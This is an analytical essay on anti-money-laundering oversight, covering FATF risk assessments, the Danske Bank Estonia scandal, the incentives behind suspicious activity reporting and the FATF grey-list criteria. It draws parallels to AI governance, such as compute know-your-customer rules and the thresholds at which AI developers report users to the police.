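FATF's revised guidance of 2024 is the closest thing to a reply, and it addresses some of the complaints. Besides asking for written reasons, FATF now wants countries to consider how reliable each data source is and to compare overlapping sources. It notes that some countries bring in risk and data experts from outside AML. Germany consulted a criminologist and a sociologist to keep the wording of its questionnaires from biasing the answers. Singapore asked foreign counterparts which laundering threats they associated with it, and their answers largely matched its own view.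 But FATF still tells countries to analyze threats and vulnerabilities "separately" and only then to consider how they interact.

The evidence on actual assessments is mixed. Later British assessments take account of how much criminals use each sector, so they no longer treat the threat as the same for all sectors. That corrects one fault but allows another, because a sector's score can stay low until cases appear, as the cryptoasset ratings showed. In the journal *Risk Analysis*, *National assessments of money laundering risks* (2024) is harsher than the 2022 study, finding no more than "minimal competence" in any of the eight countries. But it covers the same pre-2020 documents, so it cannot show whether newer ones are better.

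The widest review, the World Bank's *Lessons Learned from the First Generation of ML/TF Risk Assessments* (2023), drew on 146 country evaluations, the Bank's experience of helping with 114 national assessments, and two surveys. It described the risk-based approach after its first decade as "In Progress, Uneven, and Yet to Be Effective". Countries fell short because their assessments lacked depth and did not lead to action in proportion to risk. Some finished theirs too soon before an international evaluation to act on the findings. Formal compliance has improved more clearly. FATF reported in 2022 that compliance with its first Recommendation had risen by 24 percent during follow-up to its fourth round of evaluations.

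The timing suggests that some governments were mainly trying to pass an inspection. One official told Ferwerda and Reuter that he received no comments or requests for a briefing after his country's assessment came out. In *Insiders Warn*, the anticorruption consultant Richard Messick (2022) published a commentary by anonymous writers who saw little evidence that the assessments affected policy. All six countries in the study that had been inspected by 2019 received high marks for their assessments, so the inspections gave countries little reason to do better. Ferwerda and Reuter still think the exercise is worth doing because it makes agencies that rarely meet share what they know.

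In the EU, the auditors asked the Commission to explain changes in its ratings and to update its assessment of fast-moving industries by the end of 2021. The first assessment under the EU's new rules is due in 2028, with updates every four years instead of every two. The Commission may revise parts of it sooner, but the auditors found that it had never used a similar power it already had.

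## Danske Bank Estonia: warnings that did not lead to action

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, rightly classed the foreign customers of its Estonian branch as high risk, both at the branch and at its head office in Copenhagen. It still kept serving them for more than eight years after the first serious warnings because it believed its controls made the risk acceptable.

Much of the evidence comes from Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which the bank commissioned. The law firm also advised Danske on other matters, so it did not present its work as fully independent. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2022, is much more direct about who lied.

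### The customers and the money

In February 2007, Danske bought Sampo Bank of Finland, whose Estonian subsidiary had many customers in Russia and other former Soviet states. The subsidiary became a branch in 2008. A separate team managed its "non-resident portfolio," which usually had 3,000 to 4,000 customers at a time and about 10,000 in all. Many were shell companies that hid their owners. Some British shell companies moved millions of dollars through the branch while reporting no income or assets to the British company register.

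From 2007 to 2015, about €200 billion entered these customers' accounts from outside and left again. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of this total to be suspicious but did not estimate how much, because investigators had examined customers instead of individual payments. By September 2018 they had reviewed the 6,200 customers with the most warning signs and found almost all of them suspicious. The bank has since linked billions of dollars of the branch's transactions to money laundering and other crimes.

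This was undetected risk in the sense used earlier. The laundering was real, and the branch's own files contained evidence of it. The case shows how people can fail to act on available evidence, which is a different problem from judging an unprecedented harm that has left no evidence.

Several parties could have stopped the business. Danske could have closed the accounts, the Estonian supervisor could have ordered changes, and the American banks that handled the branch's dollar payments could have refused them. From January 2008, Estonian law also required a bank to report any customer it had reasonable grounds to suspect of laundering, even without proof of a crime. But that rule applied to one customer at a time. Nothing in Bruun & Hjejle's account suggests that Danske had decided in advance how many suspicious customers or warnings would make it close the whole portfolio.

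### The warnings of 2007 to 2013

Estonian inspectors visited the bank within months of its purchase. They found its written rules mostly adequate but its practice poor, especially in checking who its customers were. In June 2007 the Russian central bank wrote to the Danish supervisor that the Estonian bank's clients were moving billions of rubles a month in transactions of doubtful origin. The Danish supervisor forwarded the letter to Danske, where both the Executive Board (the top managers) and the Board of Directors discussed it on August 7.

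Head office replied on August 27 that the Estonian inspectors had made no "material observations." Bruun & Hjejle notes that the opposite would have been more correct. The Estonian bank did not send Copenhagen an English summary of the inspection report until September 20, so the people who wrote the reply may not have read the report. The Estonian supervisor ordered improvements, and at a follow-up inspection in 2009 it found progress but some remaining gaps in customer records.

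In August 2008, the Executive Board canceled a plan to move the Baltic branches onto the group's computer system because it would cost too much. The managers recognized that they would need to put extra effort into compliance instead. The next month, employees of an American bank that cleared the branch's dollar payments visited Estonia. Branch staff told them that when the American bank questioned a customer's payments, they advised the customer to split its business among several companies to avoid attention. Danske's compliance executives later told the American bank that it had misunderstood. They also said that automatic monitoring would reach the branch by the end of 2009, but it never did.

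In March 2010 the Executive Board learned that the branch accounted for 30 percent of Estonia's suspicious activity reports, a possible warning that someone explained as proof of Danske's high standards. When another member worried about the many Russian transfers, the executive responsible for the region, who later became chief executive, said he had seen nothing concerning.

In February 2012, the Estonian supervisor told its counterpart, the Danish FSA, that the branch's concentration of high-risk customers was not accidental. Head office asked the branch for an explanation, received a memo describing strict procedures, and repeated many of the memo's statements to the Danish FSA without checking them. According to the Danish FSA (2019), it found the bank's first reply unsatisfactory and asked for more detail. It then reviewed the written procedures and provisionally concluded that the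 controls were satisfactory.

The Danish FSA asked again in April 2013, this time about customers whom the Russian central bank considered suspicious. Danske was anxious to avoid trouble because the Danish FSA had vouched for the bank's controls to American authorities when Danske applied to open a New York branch. The Estonian supervisor examined the customers and found no significant breaches. It remained concerned but saw no reason to act immediately. From the end of 2012 until November 2013, Danske had no designated anti-money-laundering officer, although Danish law requires one.

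That summer, the American bank decided to stop serving the branch. To protect its relationship with the rest of Danske, it let the branch close the account voluntarily, which gave Danske time to find a replacement. Danske told another American bank only that it wanted to use fewer payment providers. The branch's head of AML wrote on the application form that the branch had no high-risk customers, and the new account opened in October.

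In the same month, an executive told the new chief executive that the portfolio was larger than those of competing banks and might need to shrink. The chief executive asked for a "middle ground" and a further discussion, but Bruun & Hjejle found no sign that the discussion took place.

### The whistleblower and the slow closure

On December 27, 2013, a senior branch employee emailed a member of the Executive Board and three other recipients to say that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. Head office then sent its own auditors, who confirmed within a few days that some customers were shell companies with false or insufficient information on file. A branch employee told them that staff did not identify the real owners because doing so could cause problems for clients if the Russian authorities asked for information. On February 5, 2014, the chief executive suggested that the bank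 consider immediately stopping new business and winding down the rest in a controlled way.

Two days later, a working group agreed to stop accepting new offshore customers and to end all business with intermediaries, which moved money for clients unknown to the branch. But within a week, it decided that known owners could still open accounts for new companies, and some intermediaries continued to make payments. The group had planned to clarify who should inform the authorities, but compliance staff said this was unnecessary because the bank did not yet have "any suspicion of money laundering." The legal threshold was only suspicion, and the auditors had just described customers whose owners and money nobody could identify. The low threshold had no effect because the people responsible for applying it could decide that the bank had not reached it.

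In May, Danske hired outside investigators but canceled the contract after two executives objected. Head office drew up its own list of the whistleblower's allegations, which omitted the claim that employees had colluded with customers. In October, internal auditors told the Executive Board and the directors' Audit Committee that the bank had investigated every allegation, which was untrue. In June, the chief executive had advised the Board of Directors against a hurried exit because it might lower the sale price. Bruun & Hjejle thinks he probably meant the Baltic business as a whole, and concluded that neither he nor the directors had breached their legal duties.

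The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch again in 2014, and its draft report reached Copenhagen in September. One compliance employee called its summary close to the worst they had ever read in the field. The Executive Board did not receive the report and was told only that it was very critical and that there was "no cause for panic." The Board of Directors, which was best placed to overrule the managers, received the mildest account. It heard nothing about the report in October, and in January 2015 it learned only that the final version contained critical observations.

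In early 2015 the branch still planned to keep most of the customers. It dropped that plan in the second half of the year, after the Estonian supervisor issued a formal order and another American bank refused to process the portfolio's payments. Danske then sent those payments through its remaining American bank, which had asked not to handle payments for shell companies. The last accounts closed in early 2016.

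According to the Department of Justice, the portfolio's transactions through the United States totaled about $160 billion from 2007 to 2016. About $40 billion of that came after the whistleblower's allegations. The bank did not decide to examine past transactions until the autumn of 2017, after newspapers reported on leaked banking records. Danske Bank now acknowledges that it reacted too late and too slowly.

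### Poor information

Head office in Copenhagen had a limited view of the branch, which used a separate computer system and kept many documents in Estonian or Russian. Branch employees also deceived their superiors. In July 2013, branch managers discussed how to "camouflage" the business from head office.

This explains some of the delay before 2014, but head office could have obtained better information with little effort. Its auditors found the main problems within days once someone sent them. Poor information explains much less of what happened after February 2014, when several top executives had read the auditors' findings.

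### Controls that nobody had tested

For years, internal auditors gave the branch's controls good or middling ratings.

| Audit report | Rating for AML or customer checks | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | Satisfactory | Second of five |
| August 2011 | Fair | Third of five |
| November 2012 | Extensive | Best of four |
| August 2013 | Reasonable | Second of four |
| March 2014 | Action needed | Worst of three |

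The rating dropped to the bottom of the scale within seven months, mainly because the auditors had changed. Branch employees had carried out almost all of the earlier audits, while the 2014 auditors came from head office.

Most of the reassurance that the bank and its supervisors received came directly or indirectly from the branch, although the sources seemed independent. Head office relied on the branch's memo and the local audits, and the Danish FSA relied partly on head office. In April 2013 the branch met the Estonian supervisor and wrote the minutes, which mostly summarized what the branch had said. Head office then sent those minutes to the Danish FSA as further reassurance.

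A simple formula shows how a high inherent risk can become an acceptable residual risk on paper:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − effectiveness of controls)

In a hypothetical example, a bank rates a group of customers 9 out of 10 for inherent risk and assumes that its controls remove 80 percent of that risk. The residual risk is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, which looks acceptable. If the controls remove only 10 percent, the residual risk is 8.1. The second case may be closer to what happened at Danske. The branch had reported 653 of the portfolio's customers to the authorities, while the later investigation found about 6,200 suspicious customers, nearly all from the portfolio. Even if all 653 were among them, the branch had reported only about one in ten.

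An assessor could avoid this error by giving a control no credit until someone outside the business has tested it. The residual rating would then stay at 9, and anyone who wanted to lower it would need evidence. This would be unfair to a new bank with good but untested controls, but at Danske a revealing test took only days. An AI developer makes a similar calculation when it releases a dangerous model because it expects refusals and monitoring to contain the risk. If the team that wants to launch the model also tests the safeguards, that team is in much the same position as the branch's own auditors.

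A control can also work properly but cover too little. The Canadian-owned TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 after leaving 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Checking whether staff handled alerts correctly would not have revealed this gap, because the unmonitored transactions produced no alerts. Danske's branch, by contrast, had no automatic system, although its staff told American banks that it did.

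### Profit

The portfolio contained only 2 to 4 percent of the branch's customers, but its share of the branch's profits before credit losses rose from 49 percent in 2007 to 99 percent in 2013. Closing it would have left the branch with almost no profit by that measure, so local managers had a reason to defend it.

Profit explains head office's behavior less well, since by the same measure the whole branch never contributed more than 2.4 percent of the group's profits. The branch's small size may have mattered more, because it made an expensive computer migration hard to justify and gave directors little reason to study the branch closely. In 2011 the directors saw a presentation showing that the branch's return on equity before loan losses had reached 58 percent, but the presentation did not mention the non-resident portfolio. One department at head office pointed out that unusually high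 profits are often a warning sign, but not until 2013.

Over nine years, non-resident customers brought in about 1.5 billion Danish kroner (roughly €200 million) in gross income. In December 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, the bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, around ten times that income. The department credited about $850 million of payments to other authorities against this total. bne IntelliNews' *Danske Bank pays $2bn to settle Estonian money-laundering scandal* divides the money into about $1.2 billion for the department, $672 million for Denmark and $178 million for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The SEC (2022) puts its own settlement at $413 million, but more than half of that overlaps with the other payments.

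### Two supervisors

EU law made Estonia responsible for supervising AML at the branch, while Denmark supervised the group and its management. Each country later emphasized what the other could have done. According to the Estonian central bank's *Exceptional release of cross border payments made by banks in Estonia*, the Estonian supervisor told the Danish one about its findings in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014. The Danish FSA says that Estonia had the power to stop the violations without Danish help, and that in 2013 it repeatedly offered to inspect the branch with the Estonians, who then carried out the 2014 inspections alone.

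The chairman of Finantsinspektsioon, the Estonian supervisor, said in *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018) that Bruun & Hjejle's findings confirmed the results of his agency's inspections. That is true of 2007 and 2014, but less so of 2013, when the agency saw no need for immediate action. The Danish FSA formally reprimanded Danske's directors over the branch only in March 2016, after the portfolio had closed.

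Divided responsibility probably delayed action more than it prevented it, because Estonia had the power to act throughout. It made each supervisor more likely to be reassured when the other was not alarmed. A single supervisor that read only the written procedures could have made the same mistake.

In February 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national supervisors, opened a formal investigation into whether the two agencies had broken EU law. Its Board of Supervisors rejected a proposed finding against them in April, and the EBA closed the case. The board's voting members are the heads of national supervisory agencies, whose own agencies might face similar accusations.

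The Danish FSA had by then proposed reforms in Denmark, including stronger internal controls at banks, better protection for whistleblowers and tougher consequences for managers who neglect their duties. The EU gave the EBA a larger role in AML from 2020 and later created AMLA. AMLA's full-time executive board, rather than the heads of the national agencies, will make decisions about individual firms. This removes much of the conflict of interest that the EBA's board faced in 2019, but only for the 40 institutions that AMLA will supervise directly. National supervisors will still oversee the rest, including many with branches abroad.

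## Suspicious activity reports: what a low reporting threshold does

Danske's Estonian branch reported too few suspicious customers, but a bank can also report so many that the authorities can't tell which ones deserve attention. The US financial intelligence unit, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), says in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) that American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* gives a British total of 866,616 for the year to March 2025. AI developers face a similar choice about when to report their own users, and the banks' experience suggests that a low threshold can make serious cases harder to find.

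### From suspicion to investigation

An American bank must generally file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it identifies a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to GAO, the US Government Accountability Office. Particle News' *Washington moves to pare back low value BSA reporting* summarizes the standard as knowledge or reasonable suspicion. British firms must report "knowledge or suspicion," according to AAT, an accountancy body. Neither standard specifies a minimum probability of crime. The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, explains that the vagueness is deliberate, because launderers can plan around a simple rule. For example, American banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, and launderers avoid this by splitting their deposits.

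Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash four days in a row. The bank's software raises an alert, and an analyst compares the deposits with the café's usual takings. The analyst may dismiss the alert or investigate further. After an investigation, the bank decides whether to send FinCEN a SAR explaining its suspicion. FinCEN stores the report in a database that 464 agencies can search. According to the IRS, the American tax authority, review teams in 94 federal judicial districts also meet regularly to pick out promising reports and assign them to an agency. The IRS leads or takes part in these teams.

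In Britain, a firm can also ask for consent before it moves money it suspects is criminal. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) describes a firm that doubted whether a business customer was really trading. The firm asked to pay out the customer's remaining balance and end the relationship. The agency's intelligence unit refused and sent the case to investigators, who traced the money to invoice fraud.

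Few alerts lead to a law enforcement inquiry. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks by their lobby group, counted about 16 million alerts and 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2017, or one SAR for every 25 alerts. At the median bank that kept track, 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry.

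### How many reports investigators use

The 4 percent figure probably understates how useful the reports are, since an investigator can read a SAR without ever contacting the bank. Official figures probably overstate it. FinCEN says the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports in fiscal year 2025, but does not say how many of those cases began with a report. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 database users, 90 percent said the data had helped them find new leads. FinCEN cautions that response rates were low and that it had not checked whether the people who answered were typical.

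The IRS figures are more revealing because they separate starting a case from supporting one. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7 percent of the investigations opened by the agency's criminal division began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American AML law. About nine-tenths of those reports were SARs. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written by a critic at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates from earlier years that the division opened about 2,631 investigations, and concludes that reports of all kinds started about 275 of them. The percentages imply about 308 for all reports and 275 for SARs alone, but the correction hardly weakens the argument. SARs started roughly one investigation at this agency for every 17,000 filed.

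British consent requests seem to lead to action more often. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports 57,666 of them in 2024–25. According to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, the requests led to 2,048 measures such as freezing orders, about one for every 28 requests. A single request accounted for 27 percent of the money. An official who receives one of these requests has to decide whether specific money may move, which is harder to put off than reading an ordinary report.

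### The "crying wolf" model

Takáts, then at Princeton, built the first formal model of why banks might report too much. The bank sees an uncertain signal about each transaction. Filing a report costs it something, and it pays a fine if it stays silent about a transaction that the authorities later prosecute as laundering. It pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer. The bank therefore files a report whenever

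p × d × F > c

where p is the probability that the transaction is laundering, d is the chance that the authorities discover unreported laundering, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report. The bank's reporting threshold is then c / (d × F), so a higher fine lowers it.

A hypothetical bank has 11,100 transactions, 100 of which are laundering. Of the 100 transactions that look very suspicious, 50 are laundering. Another 1,000 look slightly odd, and 40 of these are laundering. The other 10,000 look ordinary, but 10 are laundering. A report costs $100, and the authorities discover one in ten unreported laundering cases. They can investigate 100 transactions and can't tell one report from another, so they choose at random among the reports, or among all transactions if there are no reports.

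| Fine | Bank reports if the chance of laundering exceeds | Reports | Share that are laundering | Cases found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | 0 | – | 0.9 |
| $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| $100,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 8.2% | 8.2 |
| $2 million | 0.05% | 11,100 | 0.9% | 0.9 |

With the highest fine, the bank spends $1.1 million on paperwork to report everything, and the investigators do no better than if it had reported nothing. Takáts calls the rise and fall in prosecutions an "Information Laffer curve," after the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue falls once tax rates get too high.

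His own version has only two signals, high and low, but adds the cost of monitoring transactions in the first place. The fine has to be high enough to make the bank monitor and low enough to keep it from reporting everything. Such a fine exists only if

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

where m is the cost of monitoring a transaction, α is the share of transactions that are laundering and δ is the probability that the signal is right. If 1 percent of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90 percent of the time, monitoring can cost at most about eight times as much as filing a report. If software halves the cost of filing, that limit halves too. Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. He also suggests lower fines and a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well.

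The worry about reports that take little effort to file has become more practical. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *More SARs, not better ones* warned in April 2026 that AI agents would soon increase the number of filings without necessarily improving them.

An odder result is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught. A fine that used to make banks report selectively would then make them report too much.

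### Evidence for and against

Takáts tested the model against American figures from around the September 2001 attacks. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of SARs from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal prosecutions for laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. In 2005, FinCEN complained of "defensive filing" by banks that thought more reports would keep them out of trouble.

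This evidence fits the model but covers only a few years in one country. Prosecutors might, for example, have brought fewer laundering cases because they had moved to terrorism work. Takáts acknowledges that the evidence is scattered and offers his policies as suggestions.

Pressure on banks does not always dilute their reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections, using other banks to allow for general trends. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's finding if Italian banks had been reporting too little, which would put them on the rising part of the curve. Another possible explanation is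 that inspectors can criticize useless reports, whereas fines for failing to report only encourage more filing.

The model also assumes that banks are honest informants who need the right incentive. But employees at Danske's branch helped customers avoid attention, and lower fines would hardly have made them more candid. Real SARs also contain a written explanation, so investigators can usually do better than choosing at random, though how much better depends on how many reports they have time to read.

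### Keeping reports to search later

In the model, a report is useful only as an alarm. Defenders of mass reporting can answer that it is also a record investigators can search later. A SAR that nobody reads this year may show, three years later, where a fraud suspect kept an account. Agencies searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. IRS investigators searched it in 94 percent of their cases, and 88.6 percent of the cases they opened had at least one report associated with the main suspect.

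That last figure does not prove that reports pick out criminals, and treating it as proof would be another base-rate error. In two-thirds of the cases, the main suspect appeared in a cash report, which any customer who uses enough cash will generate.

Agencies also leave many records unread. According to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), GAO found that from 2014 to 2023 law enforcement used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4 percent of the roughly 167 million cash reports that banks and other firms filed in that period. The true share is probably higher, since some agencies search the data through their own systems, which handled 96 percent of all searches in 2025. The finding also covers cash reports rather than SARs, and agencies are likely to take more interest in SARs.

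Anthony argues that if the records help only after investigators have a suspect, the investigators should get a warrant instead. He recounts a former FinCEN director's story that the FBI used the data to check suspects' names and addresses. An investigator with a warrant still has to know which bank to approach, but the government can already find out through FinCEN. In fiscal year 2025, agencies used it to ask nearly 14,000 institutions about 6,883 people whom they reasonably suspected of money laundering or terrorism, and received 64,259 positive responses. These requests can serve part of the database's purpose without a stored report on every customer, though they can't recover a bank employee's suspicion that nobody wrote down.

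### Customers who lose their accounts

In Takáts's model, a bank can either report a transaction or not. A real bank can also close the account, which spares it the paperwork and the risk of a fine. Reports cost enough to make closing the account tempting. Consumer Finance Monitor cites a Bank Policy Institute survey in which a suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate. Banks have an interest in a high number, but their figure includes time spent reviewing alerts and investigating cases. At an assumed $50 an hour, one report would cost about $1,070. If a small charity's account earns the bank $300 a year, a single report costs more than three years of income from that account.

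A bank that reasons this way may refuse a whole category of customers, such as charities working in war zones or shops that send money abroad. Critics call this "debanking." The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey had about 2.36 million customers they considered high risk, and law enforcement made follow-up inquiries about 0.3 percent of them. Closing every high-risk account would therefore have removed more than 300 customers for each one who interested investigators. Some of the others may have been undetected criminals, but most probably were not.

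Closing accounts can also make crime harder to detect, because a customer who moves to cash or an unlicensed money sender no longer produces searchable records. The customer may never learn why the account was closed, because a bank must not reveal that it has filed a SAR. American regulators said in September 2026 that banks may still discuss possible fraud with a customer they have reported, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*. That could help an honest customer clear up a misunderstanding.

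FinCEN's annual review gives no figure for lost accounts. Anthony objects that the review lists only benefits and leaves out both the customers who lost accounts and the industry's compliance costs, which he estimates at $59 billion a year.

### The American reforms

The US government now accepts much of the criticism. In September 2025 John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, said that reporting should provide useful information instead of "overwhelming the system with noise," according to the law firm Orrick (2025). On October 9, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance meant to reduce defensive filing. It says that a transaction just under $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, and that banks don't have to conduct a separate review 90 days after filing or document each decision not to file. Many banks had felt obliged to justify those decisions in detail, AML Intelligence (2025)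 notes. Less paperwork saves time, but it also makes it harder for inspectors to check why a bank did not file.

Later that month the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee introduced the STREAMLINE Act to simplify reporting, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2025). The bill would raise the dollar thresholds. GAO cites a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling them would have cut cash reports by 65 percent in 2018 but SARs by only 21 percent. A higher dollar threshold is also a crude way to select serious cases, since terrorist plots can cost very little.

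The larger change is a rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April. It would let firms move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk customers. Once a bank had properly established its AML program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures to carry it out, and they would have to consult FinCEN first. In the model, this lowers the expected fine, much as Takáts recommended. But in 2007 Danske's Estonian bank had mostly adequate written rules and poor practice, and a regulator that waits for a very serious failure might miss a similar case. The proposal's success will depend on how regulators interpret "most serious."

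The comment period ended on June 9. In late October, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) still described the overhaul as proposed. On November 19, FinCEN also proposed ending the duty to re-verify a business customer's owners each time the customer opens another account. *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter article, reports that this duty currently covers about 5.46 million account openings a year.

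### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

In 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting their advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require them to do so, as it requires banks to identify their customers. Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

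Under the proposal, the duty would apply to customers who used more than a set amount of computation. Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could calculate each customer's use without looking at the customer's data. They would verify these customers' identities, keep records and report those who matched high-risk profiles drawn up by the government. The government could order a company to refuse service. Egan and Heim preferred this to relying only on controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time but can't recall an exported chip.

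A threshold based on computation is more like the $10,000 cash rule than a duty to report suspicion. Companies would know when it applied and would have less reason to report everybody. But customers could avoid it by splitting a training run among several providers, just as launderers split deposits. Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate to prevent this, and the government to revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Their scheme covered the development of models, so it would not have caught someone who asked a finished chatbot for help with a weapon.

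In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would require cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs by those customers. A year later it had not finalized the rule.

### Reporting people who misuse AI

A developer that finds a user who appears to be planning an attack can block the request, ban the account or tell the police. A report to the police is separate from the incident reports that some AI laws require. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it may refer a user to law enforcement when human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That threshold is much higher than the suspicion on which a bank files a report.

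A high threshold protects innocent users from being reported to the police. Suppose that 50 of a chatbot's 50 million users are planning a serious attack, and that an automatic filter catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging one in every 1,000 other users. The filter flags 45 real planners and about 50,000 innocent people. If the developer forwarded every flag, fewer than one report in 1,000 would concern a real plot, and innocent users such as novelists and biology students would have police files. Human review can remove many of these false flags. But a threshold that requires imminent danger will miss an attacker who collects laboratory advice over many months, which is the pattern a developer worried about biological weapons should expect.

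Developers might still drift toward reporting everyone. A company that kept quiet about a future mass killer would face lawsuits and public anger, whatever fine the law set. The attack would also come to light, so d in the model is close to 1. Suppose the company expects silence to cost it $100 million if the user attacks, and a carefully reviewed report costs $1,000. It would then report any user it thought had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack. To bring the threshold back up to 10 percent, a government would have to charge $10 million per report. That fee would be absurd, so Takáts's reporting fee would not work here, though it may suit banks.

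Legal protection for a documented, reasonable decision not to report would help more, because it would directly reduce the penalty for not reporting. It should not cover a company that never looked or one that ignored its own reviewers. A government could test developers by having people pose as users, some presenting dangerous plans and others making innocent requests that sound alarming. It could penalize a developer for missing too many of the dangerous cases or for reporting too many of the harmless ones.

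Developers could also attach a rough probability to each report. Excessive reporting is so harmful in the model partly because a report is only a yes or a no, so a bank can't tell the authorities that it is barely suspicious. If a developer marked 20 reports as 50 percent likely to be serious and 5,000 as 1 percent likely, the police could investigate the 20 first.

Those probabilities will mean little unless the developer learns how its earlier reports turned out. Banks seldom learn this about theirs. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* says that reviewers judge a SAR largely by how well the bank wrote it, not by whether it helped an investigation. Congress called for more routine feedback to banks in its 2020 reform, and in March 2025 the IRS announced a partnership with banks for that purpose. The police could give a developer feedback without grading every report. If they followed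 up a random sample of 500 and found that 25 concerned real threats, they could estimate that 5 percent of all that developer's reports did, give or take about 2 points. The estimate would cover only users the developer had reported, so the government would still need the testers to find out how many dangerous users the developer had missed.

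## The FATF grey list: escalation based on weak controls

A bank needs a suspicious transaction before it files a report. FATF can act against a whole country without one, because it judges the quality of the country's controls, whether or not anyone is known to have evaded them. A country that scores badly enough usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF may publicly name it as a jurisdiction "under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. Foreign banks tend to be more cautious about countries on the list.

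### How badly a country has to score

Officials from other countries carry out the reviews, which FATF calls mutual evaluations. They grade the country's laws against each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They also rate how well the system works in practice as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "immediate outcomes." One outcome is that people who spread weapons of mass destruction can't raise or move money.

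For the round of evaluations that began in 2024, FATF (2024) refers a country for closer review if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It is partially compliant or non-compliant with at least 15 of the 40 Recommendations.
- It falls short in the same way on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
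- It gets low or moderate grades on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two lows.
- It gets low grades on at least six outcomes.

In the previous round, the first condition required 20 poor grades instead of 15. FATF's regional body for West Africa, GIABA (2026), uses the same four conditions.

None of them mentions a scandal or an attack. Criminal cases still matter indirectly, because evaluators look at investigations and prosecutions when they grade the outcomes. A lack of cases can therefore count against a country, whereas it helped keep the early British rating of cryptoassets low.

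The table applies the conditions to four invented countries.

| Country | Poor grades on the 40 Recommendations | Poor grades on the six core ones | Outcomes rated low | Outcomes rated moderate | Referred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 8 | 2 | 1 | 10 | No |
| D | 14 | 2 | 5 | 3 | No |

Country C escapes even though it does no better than moderate on anything, while B is caught despite doing well on two outcomes. D also escapes, because it falls one short on every condition. C and D would still have to report their progress after about three years, but without the same threat of listing. Any fixed threshold produces odd results like these. A single grade can also decide whether a country escapes, so governments have a strong reason to argue over it.

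### From referral to the list

FATF prioritizes the referred countries that matter most to international finance: its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits). The others remain in a pool, from which FATF can select a country for review at any time.

Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed get special treatment even if they pass the $10 billion mark. When it announced the change in October 2024, FATF (2024) said it would not prioritize them unless it agreed that they posed a significant risk. Under the procedures, however, such a country goes into the pool if the reviewers agree that it does *not* pose a significant risk. If the reviewers disagree, the procedures therefore keep the country under review, whereas the announcement implies that it would not be prioritized.

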